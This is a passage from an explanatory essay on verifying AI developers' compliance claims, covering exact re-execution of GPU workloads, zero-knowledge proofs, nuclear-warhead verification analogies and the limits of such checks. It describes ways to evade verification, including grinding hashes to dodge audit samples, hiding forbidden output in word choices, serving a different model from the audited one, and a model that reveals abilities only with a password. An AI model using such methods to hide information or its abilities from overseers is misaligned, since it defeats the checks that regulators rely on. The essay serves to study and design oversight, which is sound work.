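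The developer must commit to its records before it learns which ones the Verifier will check. If it knew the 300 records in advance, it could record those honestly and falsify the rest. The developer must also be unable to influence the choice. If the parties saved a message by calculating the sample from a hash of the records, the developer could change an unimportant bit and recompute the hash until the sample missed every false record. With 1% of records false, a sample misses them all about one time in 20, so this would take about 20 attempts on average. If the Verifier instead makes a fresh random choice after the commitment, the developer gets only one attempt.

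### Why a re-run gives a slightly different result

An honest developer can fail a re-run, because GPUs don't always give the same result twice. They store numbers with limited precision and round after adding, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

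A GPU splits long sums among many small units that work in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary between runs, which can slightly change the total. In training, each step starts from the result of the last, so two runs gradually diverge. In inference, a tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

If honest re-runs rarely match exactly, a cheating developer can blame rounding for a mismatch that has another cause. It could also send out forbidden results inside ordinary-looking answers by encoding them in the choice between almost equally likely words.

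Much of the variation is predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models repeatedly on NVIDIA GPUs with ordinary software. The results were identical to the last bit when the runs used the same GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs, and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only some compressed models gave random differences, because their software let parallel units add to the same total in whatever order they finished.

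Of these conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference. The developer can record it as one whole number each time the model runs, which adds almost no overhead, and the facility can then reproduce the answer exactly.

The facility would normally need the same type of GPU. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that results always matched between two machines with H100s, and never between an H100 and the older A100. Cankaya wrote a program that exactly imitates several types of GPU on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a model with four billion weights. This would let each side re-run the work on hardware it trusts, but it is a proof of concept that nobody has yet made fast.

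### Forcing exact results or allowing a tolerance

In training, the developer can force the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, but this slows them down because they have to wait for one another. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown by training a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Each step took 1.6% longer when the training texts were 2,048 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), 3.9% longer at 4,096 tokens and 8.2% longer at 8,192. Slowdowns of that size would add $1.6 million to $8.2 million to a training budget of $100 million.

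These figures may be too low for a frontier run. The test divided the work among GPUs in only one way, while large runs often also split single calculations among the GPUs in a server. The standard ways of making those split calculations exactly reproducible slow communication between the GPUs by 64% or more. The researchers think specially written software could avoid most of this loss.

Other measurements vary widely:

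- *ReplayAudit* reproduced all 2,100 tested steps of fine-tuning exactly, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. In the main runs each step took 9–11% longer.
- *DASH* (2026) covers only one stage of training, the backward pass of attention. (Attention is the part of a model that relates words to one another, and the backward pass works out how to adjust the weights.) A standard exact mode can lower the throughput of this stage by up to 37.9%. Better scheduling made the exact version up to 1.28 times faster.
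- *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run designed for complete auditing. On one server, the faster of its two reproducible versions was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch, the usual software.
- *Verde* (2025) fixes the order of operations so that different types of GPU give the same result. Training a small language model this way took up to four times as long on some machines, and the method worked only with a single GPU in each.

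*LLM-42* (2026) found that a widely used program lost 24–36% of its throughput when serving customers in exact mode. The paper's method reduces this loss by giving exact results only for the requests that need them. This wouldn't help a developer facing random checks, because the developer can't know in advance which requests the Verifier will pick. Recording the batch size avoids the problem.

The other remedy is to accept small differences. In Shavit's scheme, a re-run passes if the new checkpoint is close enough to the recorded one. This adds no overhead to training, but a developer can cheat as long as the deviation stays within the tolerance, and the published forgeries relied on inexact checks of this kind. Statistical tests can limit, but not eliminate, the information a developer can hide in its answers.

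Exact re-runs also reduce storage needs. For a model with 405 billion weights, saving the weights after each of 100,000 training steps would take 81 million GB. If training is exactly repeatable, the developer can save them after every hundredth step, which takes 810,000 GB, and recreate the rest on request. Without exact repeatability, the recreated weights would not match their recorded hashes.

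A Verifier that cares mainly about large training runs could probably allow small mismatches at first, since a hidden run would leave many suspicious records. Exact matching is much safer against a rival state with years to study the test, and an overhead of a few percent seems acceptable if it stays that low for frontier runs.

### What remains to be built

No one has built the whole system. The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is still a design, although its developers expect a demonstration device to cost only about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Commercial taps exist, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of none that has an open, formally verified design and can hash 400 gigabits a second.

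Training is harder to record than inference. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, so a tap at the edge of the group can record the prompts and answers. A training run may fill a data centre, and most of the revealing traffic stays inside. Taps on the internal cables would have to handle far more data. The Verifier would also need a way to match the bytes on a cable to steps in the calculation, and the layout of those bytes currently depends on software settings. Taps between servers also miss traffic between GPUs in the same server.

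Radio signals or power lines could also carry data past the taps. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below about a kilobit per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At that speed, the 810 GB of weights in the example would take about 205 years to get out, but a page of text would take only 16 seconds. The limit would therefore stop a developer from smuggling out the weights of a secretly trained model, but not from sending out a short answer the model produced.

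The parties also need a way to tell hardware faults from cheating. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a frontier training run of about ten million GPU-hours would suffer 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors, which change a result without warning. If 1,000 such errors each spoiled a different one of a million records, an audit of 300 records would have a 26% chance of finding at least one, even if the developer was honest. A Verifier that treated every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but excusing every mismatch would let a developer pass off cheating as hardware error. It may help to learn what ordinary faults look like and then check more records after a mismatch.

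This covers only the data centres that the Verifier knows about. Even there, the sealed facility may be the hardest part to agree on, because it brings the developer's weights and customer data together with computers that the Verifier controls. The two sides still have to settle who installs and guards these computers, and how to power them without leaking data. Cankaya would replace the facility with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical, because the Verifier's computers would then never handle the developer's secrets.

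## The case for zero-knowledge proofs

Attestation requires the Verifier to trust the Prover's chips, and re-execution requires both sides to trust a sealed facility. Supporters of zero-knowledge proofs prefer to rely on mathematics instead. The Prover runs its model on any hardware, computes a proof of the result and sends the proof to the Verifier, who checks it on an ordinary computer.

The regulator doesn't have to worry that the developer has hacked its own chips, because even a hacked chip can't produce a valid proof of a false result. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions instead of trust in a chip vendor, and that anyone can check the proof. This is a large advantage when the parties are rival states. China could check an American developer's proof with software written in China, without trusting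 an American company's root key or sending an inspector, and other governments could check the same proof.

Proofs also avoid the main weakness of sampling, which is that it is likely to miss rare violations. A rule could require a proof for every answer.

Zero-knowledge proofs require a lot of computing power, since proving an AI computation takes far longer than running it. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Wang (2025) expects this barrier to shrink as cryptography and hardware improve. Wang also sees drawbacks in secure hardware: its design is proprietary, its memory is limited, and attackers can extract secrets from it through side channels such as timing.

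### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

An ordinary proof usually reveals more than the claim it proves. The simplest way to show that 3233 isn't prime is to give its factors, 61 and 53, but in the RSA example those factors were the tester's secret. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) showed that some claims can be proved while revealing essentially nothing beyond their truth. In their proofs, unlike textbook ones, the Verifier asks questions and accepts a tiny risk of error.

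A zero-knowledge proof has three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the Verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no Prover can get the Verifier to accept it, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the Verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

The third property requires a definition of "learning nothing." The 1985 paper gives the example of a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. The call would be a waste of time if the reporter could make up conversations that nobody could tell from real ones. The journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), formally requires that the Verifier could have computed for itself whatever it sees during the proof, knowing only that the statement is true. This must hold even if the Verifier breaks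 the rules and asks trick questions.

The first zero-knowledge proofs all came from number theory. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson then showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption exists. NP contains the statements that someone could check quickly if they had the right evidence. "I have a file with the March hash, and it gives this answer to this prompt" is such a statement, and the weights are the evidence. The developer could therefore prove it in principle, and most research since has been about making such proofs efficient enough to use.

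### Proving knowledge of a secret number

Claus Schnorr's 1989 protocol is simple enough to work through by hand. In it, the Prover shows that it knows the private key for a public key without revealing the private key.

The calculation uses powers of 2 and keeps only the remainders after division by 23. Since 2^11 = 2048 has remainder 1, the remainders repeat every 11 steps, so exponents matter only mod 11. The Prover's secret is x = 7, and its public key is y = 13, the remainder of 2^7 = 128. If 23 is replaced by a prime hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to find x from y.

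1. The Prover picks a random number, k = 3, and keeps it secret. It sends the first message, 2^3 = 8.
2. The Verifier sends a random challenge, 5.
3. The Prover replies with k + 5x mod 11. This is 3 + 35 = 38, which leaves 5.
4. The Verifier checks that 2 to the power of the reply equals the first message times y to the power of the challenge. On the left, 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9. On the right, 13^5 leaves 4, and 8 × 4 = 32 also leaves 9.

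The two sides agree because 2^(k + 5x) equals 2^k × (2^x)^5. *Schnorr Non-interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof* (Hao, 2017), a specification for programmers, subtracts in step 3 instead of adding, which does not affect security.

Anyone who can answer two different challenges after the same first message can work out the secret. If the Verifier had sent 6 instead of 5, the reply would have been 3 + 42 = 45, which is 1 mod 11. The challenges differ by one, so the replies differ by x, and 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 mod 11, the secret. A cheating Prover who can't work out the secret can therefore prepare for at most one challenge, and has a 1 in 11 chance that the Verifier picks it. With a 128-bit challenge, the chance falls to 1 in 2^128. An honest Prover must never reuse k, because replies to two different challenges with the same k would reveal the secret.

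The Verifier also learns nothing about x, because anyone can write a convincing record of the conversation without knowing x by working backwards. For example, someone could choose the challenge 5 and the reply 3 first. The check then requires 2^3 = 8 to equal the first message times 4, so the first message must be 2, and the record "2, 5, 3" passes. Cryptographers call this procedure a simulator. Simulated records follow the same distribution as genuine ones, so a genuine record can't contain anything useful about x. The procedure doesn't help anyone cheat in a live conversation, where the first message has to come before the challenge.

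This argument assumes that the Verifier picks its challenges at random, as Hao notes. *Interactive Sigma Proofs* (Orrù and Yun, 2025) is a draft internet standard for a family of proofs with the same three moves.

### Replacing the challenge with a hash

A live conversation convinces only the Verifier who takes part in it. If the regulator showed a customer a record of the conversation, the customer could object that the regulator had simulated it. A developer with a million customers would also have to hold a separate conversation with each of them.

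Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way around this in 1986. The Prover computes the challenge itself by hashing the first message together with the public key and any other details of the statement. It can't choose the challenge, because any change to the first message gives an unrelated hash. It can no longer work backwards either, because it would need the challenge before writing the first message, and the challenge is computed from that message. Anyone can check the resulting file at any time without contacting the Prover.

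A cheat can now privately try first messages until one produces a challenge they can answer. In the toy example this would take only about 11 tries, so real challenges have to be long. Hao also requires clear boundaries between the hashed items, and requires the hash to include the Prover's identity so that others can't reuse the proof as their own. If the Prover adds a message to the hash, the proof becomes a signature on that message. The elliptic-curve signature described earlier is Schnorr's proof in this form.

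### Turning a computation into equations

Running a language model is much more complex than knowing a secret number. To prove that such a large computation was done correctly, the developer first has to rewrite it as equations.

Suppose one unit of a model multiplies the inputs 3 and 2 by two hidden weights and adds the results to get 22. The equations are m₁ = 3 × w₁, m₂ = 2 × w₂ and m₁ + m₂ = 22. The Verifier knows 3, 2 and 22. The Prover must show that it knows values satisfying all three equations, here w₁ = 4, w₂ = 5, m₁ = 12 and m₂ = 10. These hidden values are the witness. For a large model, the witness includes every weight and every intermediate result.

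The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, such as the remainders after division by a large prime, where no result needs rounding. Weights are usually fractions, so the developer first scales them up and rounds them to whole numbers. With a scale of 1,000, for instance, 0.1254 becomes 125. The proof is then about the rounded model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) puts the relative error from this rounding at up to one part in a thousand, and calls for auditors to confirm that it is small enough for the rule being checked.

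The Prover next commits to the whole witness so that it can't change any value later. The proof system then combines all the equations into polynomials and checks them at random points. Testing a few randomly chosen equations instead would have the same weakness as sampling records, because it would probably miss one false equation among a billion. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, just as two different straight lines meet at most once, so a single false equation changes the combined polynomial almost everywhere. If the degree is a billion and the field has 2^128 elements, a check at one random point misses the error with a probability of about 3 in 10^30.

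### Freivalds' test for matrix products

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product of two matrices without repeating the multiplication.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The Prover claims that A × B has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. The Verifier picks a random pair of numbers, say (1, 2), and multiplies each matrix by it:

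- B times (1, 2) is (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23).
- A times (17, 23) is (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143).
- The claimed product times (1, 2) is (19 + 44, 43 + 102) = (63, 145).

Since 143 and 145 differ, the claim is false. The Verifier would have missed this error if the second random number had been 0, but when the numbers come from a large field, the chance of missing any error is negligible. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the usual method takes 10^12 multiplications, while the test takes 3 × 10^8.

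In a zero-knowledge proof, the Verifier can't see the matrices, so the Prover builds a similar test into the equations. Wang's version needs about 2 × 10^8 constraints for two matrices of this size, instead of 10^12.

### Sumcheck

The sumcheck protocol lets a Verifier check the total of a very large number of terms while calculating only one value itself. For example, if f(a, b) = 2a + ab + 3b, and a and b can each be 0 or 1, the four possible values are 0, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 11.

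1. The Prover claims that the total is 11. It adds up f over both values of b, leaves a open as X, and sends the result: f(X, 0) + f(X, 1) = 5X + 3.
2. The Verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 3 + 8 = 11, as claimed. It picks a random challenge, 4, and computes 5 × 4 + 3 = 23. The Prover now has to show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) = 23.
3. The Prover sends f(4, X) = 8 + 7X.
4. The Verifier puts in 0 and 1 again and gets 8 + 15 = 23. It picks another challenge, 5, and computes 8 + 7 × 5 = 43.
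5. The Verifier calculates f(4, 5) for itself. It gets 8 + 20 + 15 = 43, so it accepts.

If the Prover had claimed 12 instead, it would have needed a different line in the first step, such as 6X + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. This line meets the true one only at X = 0. At the challenge 4 it gives 27 instead of 23, so the Prover would have had to defend a second false claim. The Verifier would have found the mismatch at the last step, when it calculates f for itself. The Prover avoids detection only if a challenge happens to be a value of X where a false line meets the true one.

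Each extra variable doubles the number of terms but adds only one round, so 40 rounds cover about a trillion terms. The method suits AI because models compute many matrix products, and each entry in a matrix product is a sum. Thaler's *Modern Verifiable Computation* dates a sumcheck protocol for matrix products to 2013 and a more general method, GKR, to 2008. GKR starts from the model's answer and works back one layer at a time until only claims about the prompt and the weights are left. The Prover proves the claims about the weights by opening its commitment at a random point. Messages like 5X + 3 leak a little information about f, so zero-knowledge versions mask them with random values.

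Some steps in a model don't translate easily into sums and products. One common step replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. For such steps the two sides agree on a table of all valid pairs of input and output, and the Prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. For whole numbers from −128 to 127, the table has 256 rows. It contains (−3, 0) and (5, 5), but not (−3, 3). These lookups take more computation as the table grows, which is another reason to round the model's numbers coarsely.

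### Short proofs, setup secrets and virtual machines

A proof is succinct if its length and the time needed to check it grow far more slowly than the computation. zkLLM, a system that Xia and colleagues review, produces a proof of less than 200 kB for a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. The weights take up 26 GB at two bytes each.

A proof can also show that other proofs are valid. Wang splits a model's computation into small pieces and proves that each one was done correctly. Each new proof then shows that two earlier proofs are valid, until only one is left. The length of that final proof doesn't depend on the size of the model. Wang built the system around DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights.

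Succinct proofs don't automatically hide anything. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, complain that the cryptocurrency industry often says "ZK" when it means only that a proof is short. A developer who assumed that any proof labelled "ZK" would hide its model's weights might leak information about them.

Some of the shortest proofs also need a trusted setup. Before anyone can make a proof, someone has to generate public parameters from a secret random number and then destroy the number. Anyone who kept it could forge proofs of false statements. One such system, Groth16, needs a new setup for each computation. PLONK, from 2019, can reuse one setup for many computations, and STARKs need no secret but have longer proofs. Even rival states may be able to manage the problem by generating the parameters together. A forger would then need every state's share of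 the secret, so each state is safe as long as it destroys its own.

Writing equations for every new program is slow and error-prone. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) avoids most of this work. Its designers write the equations for a simple processor once, with rules such as "if the instruction is ADD, the result must be the sum of the two inputs". The Prover can then prove that any program compiled for that processor ran correctly. This is usually less efficient than using equations written for one program, so a zkVM suits small programs better than large models. For instance, a program could check the signatures on a developer's workload certificates, add up the operations, and output only whether the total is below 10^25. The regulator would not learn how many chips the developer used or for how long.

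### What a developer can prove about a model

The developer in the running example would want to prove three kinds of statement.

| Statement | What the regulator sees | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| This committed model gave this output | The commitment, the prompt and the answer | The weights and all intermediate results |
| It reached this score on this test | The commitment, the test and the score | The weights and the individual answers |
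| This training update was computed correctly | Commitments to the data and to the weights before and after | The data and both sets of weights |

For the first statement, the developer has to prove that it knows a file with the March hash, much as Schnorr's protocol proves knowledge of a secret key. Proving only that such a file exists would be worthless, because many possible files share each hash, and some file with the March hash would produce almost any answer. Since nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, the file the developer knows must be the March file. Balan and colleagues draw the same distinction between proving a statement and proving knowledge of the evidence for it. SHA-256 is awkward to express in field equations, so many proof systems use other hash functions or commitments. The tester in March should record whichever kind of hash or commitment the June proofs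 will need.

To prove the second statement, the developer has to run the model on the test questions, so it has to see them. A zero-knowledge proof hides the Prover's data from the Verifier, but not the other way round. The tester can withhold the questions until the developer has committed to its weights, but can't safely reuse those questions on a later model.

The third statement could support the compute claim. The equations for an update fix the number of operations it takes. If the developer proves 100,000 updates of 8 × 10^19 operations each, the total is 8 × 10^24, below the threshold. As with workload certificates, the updates would have to form an unbroken chain from random starting weights. According to Xia and colleagues, researchers can merge the proofs of single steps into one certificate for a whole run. The fine-tuning steps in their review are for models with up to 13 billion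 weights.

Xia and colleagues also describe an audit that needs less computation, which proves that a finished model performs as claimed on inputs the auditor picks. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how long training took, but for the same reason the audit can't show how much compute went into the model. Other proofs cover a dataset's composition or the removal of someone's data from a trained model. In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no system that linked all the stages from raw data to the answer a customer receives.

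None of these statements is about the place or number of chips, because a proof can only be about the result of a calculation.

### From benchmark scores to audits

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) worked out the March and June claims together. Their software, ezkl, converts a model from a common file format into equations. They tried it on models ranging from simple classifiers to a small GPT-2-style language model. For the simplest model, which reads handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test set came to less than 100 MB.

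If the developer publishes a separate proof for every test question, outsiders see all the answers, which a rival could use to train a copy of the model. Outsiders could also discover things the developer never meant to show, for example that a face-recognition system with a good overall score works much better on white men. Another proof can combine the answers and reveal only the score, which protects the developer but prevents outsiders from making such discoveries.

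Each proof includes a hash of the weights, so a customer can later ask for a proof that a particular answer came from the model with the published score. South and colleagues suggest a "predict, then prove" approach, in which the developer answers the customer at once, saves the data needed for the proof, and computes the proof seconds or days later. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, but the developer can save the data for every token and then prove them all in parallel.

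To save effort, the developer might prove only the answers that customers or regulators challenge. This would bring back the limits of sampling, but unlike in a test of the public product, the developer couldn't swap in a better-behaved model, because it would have given the answer before knowing that anyone would challenge it. The developer should sign each answer so that it can't later claim the customer made it up. It also has to serve the same rounded version of the model that it can prove, and record any random choices the model makes. Otherwise, an honest developer might be unable to prove its own answers.

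Scaramuzza and colleagues designed ZKMLOps, a procedure for full audits, and used a bank as their example. An auditor wants evidence that the bank's credit scores come from an approved model, and the bank wants to keep the model secret. The bank commits to a bundle of the weights, equations and lookup tables. A Merkle root fixes the set of approved inputs. The bank then proves that the committed model gave a certain score on one of these inputs, and the auditor checks the proof against the commitment and the root. The auditor still has to decide whether the approved inputs were suitable and whether the proved statement is the one the law requires.

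The researchers say that their method shifts the auditor's trust from the bank's honesty to the cryptography and the way the proof refers to the bundle. They also point out that the bank could keep proving things about the approved bundle while scoring real customers with another model, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. They suggest closing this gap with remote attestation or a hash chain of every answer served, so their design uses proofs together with the other technologies.

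They tested the procedure on models with between 110 and 3.5 million weights and concluded that full proofs suit occasional audits better than constant monitoring.

### Nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have already tried to build zero-knowledge proofs for use between rival states. Before a state gets credit for dismantling a nuclear warhead, an inspector needs to know that the warhead is genuine but must not learn how it works. The older proposal was an "information barrier", a machine that measures the warhead in detail but shows only a green or red light. However, the host might rig the machine, or the inspector might bug it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed never measuring the secret information at all.

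*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) explains the idea with marbles. The host has two bags and wants to prove that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. It prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. The inspector chooses nine pairs and counts them. The host then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If each bag holds 40 marbles and each bucket already held 613, the inspector counts 653 in both. The inspector learns that the bags match, but not that each holds 40. If the host had put unequal numbers in one pair of buckets, there would be only a 1 in 10 chance that the inspector left that pair uncounted.

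The warhead test uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam passes through the warhead into detectors, where the neutrons leave tiny bubbles in a gel. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with as many bubbles as a genuine warhead would prevent. If a detector would collect 1,000 bubbles with nothing in the beam and 300 with a genuine warhead in the way, the host loads it with 700. After the test, every detector shows about 1,000 bubbles if the warhead is genuine, which is the number an empty detector would collect with nothing in the beam. The inspector could have predicted that count without the test, so it reveals nothing else about the warhead.

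The host could try to cheat with a fake warhead and detectors loaded to match it. To catch this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on the warhead under inspection and which to use on a warhead known to be genuine. A cheating host has an even chance of a mismatch each round. Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on stand-ins for warheads, made from two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a metal hood. They used seven detectors and set the expected total at 1,191 bubbles. When the test object matched the reference, the counts scattered randomly around that number. The test clearly detected three fakes, made by swapping the cubes from left to right, adding a steel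 cube or removing one. The fourth fake, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect. A true match would give a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time, and the researchers recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such cases.

The experiment used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. The secrecy also depends on the host's honesty, because presenting a fake creates a mismatch that can reveal something about the objects, which the researchers regard as a deterrent to cheating. Another team, in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), had the host put a secret filter in the beam so that inspectors could measure only the filter and the object together. But *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) reported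 that decades of research had not produced an optimal protocol.

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties, because digital results have no neutron noise and two copies of a model can match exactly. Proofs about warheads and proofs about models still both need a trustworthy reference. Philippe and colleagues suggest that the inspector pick a warhead from a missile in active service, since a state is unlikely to deploy fakes. For the developer, the reference is the model that the tester examined in March.

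## The case against relying on such proofs

Every proof described so far starts from something the Prover has put forward, such as a model, a training log or a list of chips. Even if every signature is genuine and every proof is sound, the Prover may have left something out, or the rule may be the wrong one. The keys may also give whoever holds them too much power, and much of what these proofs need doesn't exist yet.

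### Chips that nobody declared

A developer can prove that it knows a file with a given hash and that the file gives a particular answer, but it can't prove in the same way that it has no other file, because no calculation on the declared files reveals whether there are others. Cryptography can prove some negatives, such as the absence of a document from a sorted Merkle tree, but only about what the developer has declared. Similarly, a developer could have every chip in its known data centre attested and still train a second model in a warehouse abroad.

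People already hide AI chips on a large scale, though mainly from export officials. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation which found that NVIDIA chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that some shipments contain a handful of GPUs, while others contain 10,000 and go straight into a data centre. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips passed the European threshold within a month.

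The hidden chips don't have to be in one place. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections. The machines that trained one model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which makes such a run hard to recognise from its network traffic. A developer could also split a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small job. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each.

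### Accounting for the missing chips

Defenders reply that the Verifier can check the negative claim by counting chips. If it knows how many chips exist and what each one did, it can rule out a secret training run. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction, using inspections, cameras and serial numbers that are hard to fake. The factories are a good place to start because fewer than two dozen worldwide could make such advanced chips in 2023. Chips sold before the scheme began would be harder to trace.

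The required completeness of the count depends on the rule. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and the Verifier can account for 98% of them. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, the other 2,000 could perform 10^25 operations in about 145 days, so the count would be too incomplete to enforce the European threshold. They would need about 40 years to reach a limit of 10^27 operations.

Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a fixed margin of error becomes more dangerous over time. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to prevent violations indefinitely at any fixed amount of compute. They see verification as a way to monitor the newest models, so that others can prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

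A Verifier can also look for large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared satellites can detect. But power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from other computing such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would give false alarms. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites only as supplements, because a state could build underground or underwater. Building underwater carries its own risk of exposure, since few companies have experience of it and hiring one would mean more people who might reveal the project.

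Large AI projects involve many people anyway. The papers that introduced GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors. The formula for sampling records also works here. If each of 300 people has an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. If the developer confines the secret to 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a government that frightens one employee into silence can probably frighten the rest.

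Baker and colleagues suggest giving employees regular in-person meetings with the Verifier and letting them see some of their employer's declarations in confidence. An employee who doesn't know what the employer declared can't tell that it was false. The researchers also warn that whistleblowing may become less reliable as AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer people need to know about a project.

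That leaves espionage, which doesn't need the Prover's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Third countries can't easily check such evidence, but if the United States and China had an agreement, third countries might reasonably expect each to watch the other.

None of this requires cryptography, so a critic may ask what the proofs add. They provide a check on declared data centres, which stops a cheat from taking the cheapest route of using the chips, buildings and staff it already has. It then has to obtain a second set in secret, and each purchase or new recruit is another chance of discovery.

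### Rules that miss the danger

Even if the Verifier finds every chip, the rule it enforces may not make anyone safer. *Beyond Training*, a second paper by Ansari (September 2026), estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by roughly a factor of three a year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations in 2023, when the European threshold was set, would take less than 4 × 10^23 in 2026. A developer could honestly prove that it had stayed far below the threshold and still have a model as capable as those the law was written for.

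A developer can also add abilities after the main training. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% as much compute as the original training. The developer can instead spend more compute when people use the model, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. The thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the revoked American order count only training compute. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that gets many attempts.

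If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, a tester who runs it once will probably see it fail. A user who runs it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent, though the user still has to recognise which attempt worked.

A test score can therefore be accurate and still poorly predict how the model behaves in use. The tester in March may have asked each question once, without giving the model any tools. In June, a model with the same weights, and so the same hash, may be able to search the web, run programs and keep notes between tasks. The model may also have abilities that it shows only when given a password, as in the earlier example.

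Defenders answer that a proof establishes a fact, and that choosing the rule is a separate task. Baker and colleagues recommend cautious, regularly reviewed limits where nobody can define the danger precisely. They also point out that much of the verification work is the same for any rule. The Verifier must establish which model, data and code the developer used, and can then run whatever tests the rule requires. If a regulator replaced a compute threshold with a test of hacking ability, it would need new questions but could keep the hashes, signatures and sealed facilities.

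This is a good answer to the charge that proofs are useless, but it doesn't remove the danger that regulators will choose rules because compliance with them is easy to prove. Compute appeals to regulators partly because they can count it. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem either. Ansari cites research that found a threshold low enough to block attacks from very small models would disrupt many harmless uses in universities and businesses.

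### What the regulator would still not know

Even if the developer in the running example passed every check on its declared chips and models, the regulator would still have large gaps in its knowledge.

| What the developer has proved | What the regulator still doesn't know |
|---|---|
| The model answering customers in June has the March hash | Whether the developer is using another model privately |
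| The declared training took 8 × 10^24 operations | Whether undeclared chips trained a larger model, and whether the declared model learnt from it |
| The model scored 73 in March | Whether a model with that score is safe, and what it can do with the tools and extra attempts available in June |

The middle row describes a way around the threshold that Ansari takes from earlier research. The developer trains a large "teacher" model, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller model for sale, a technique called distillation. If training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 operations on undeclared chips, the smaller model's training record would still begin with random weights, every recorded step would be genuine, and the recorded total would be 8 × 10^24 operations.

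The teacher model influences the smaller model through the training data. The developer can commit to the data with a hash or show the regulator the text, but the regulator still couldn't tell for certain which model wrote it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the teacher's compute doesn't count towards the smaller model's total, so the developer's figure would be correct. The regulator would have to discover the teacher by other means, such as a missing batch of chips or an employee who worked on it.

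### Keys that can switch chips off

Verification may also give the Verifier, or the chipmaker, too much power. Whoever holds the key that approves a chip's software could issue an update that slows or disables the chip.

Licensing schemes would build in this power deliberately. In a RAND design that Ansari describes, a GPU would fall to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. Another proposal would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each would control a piece of essential circuitry and count down an allowance that only a newly signed licence could renew. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

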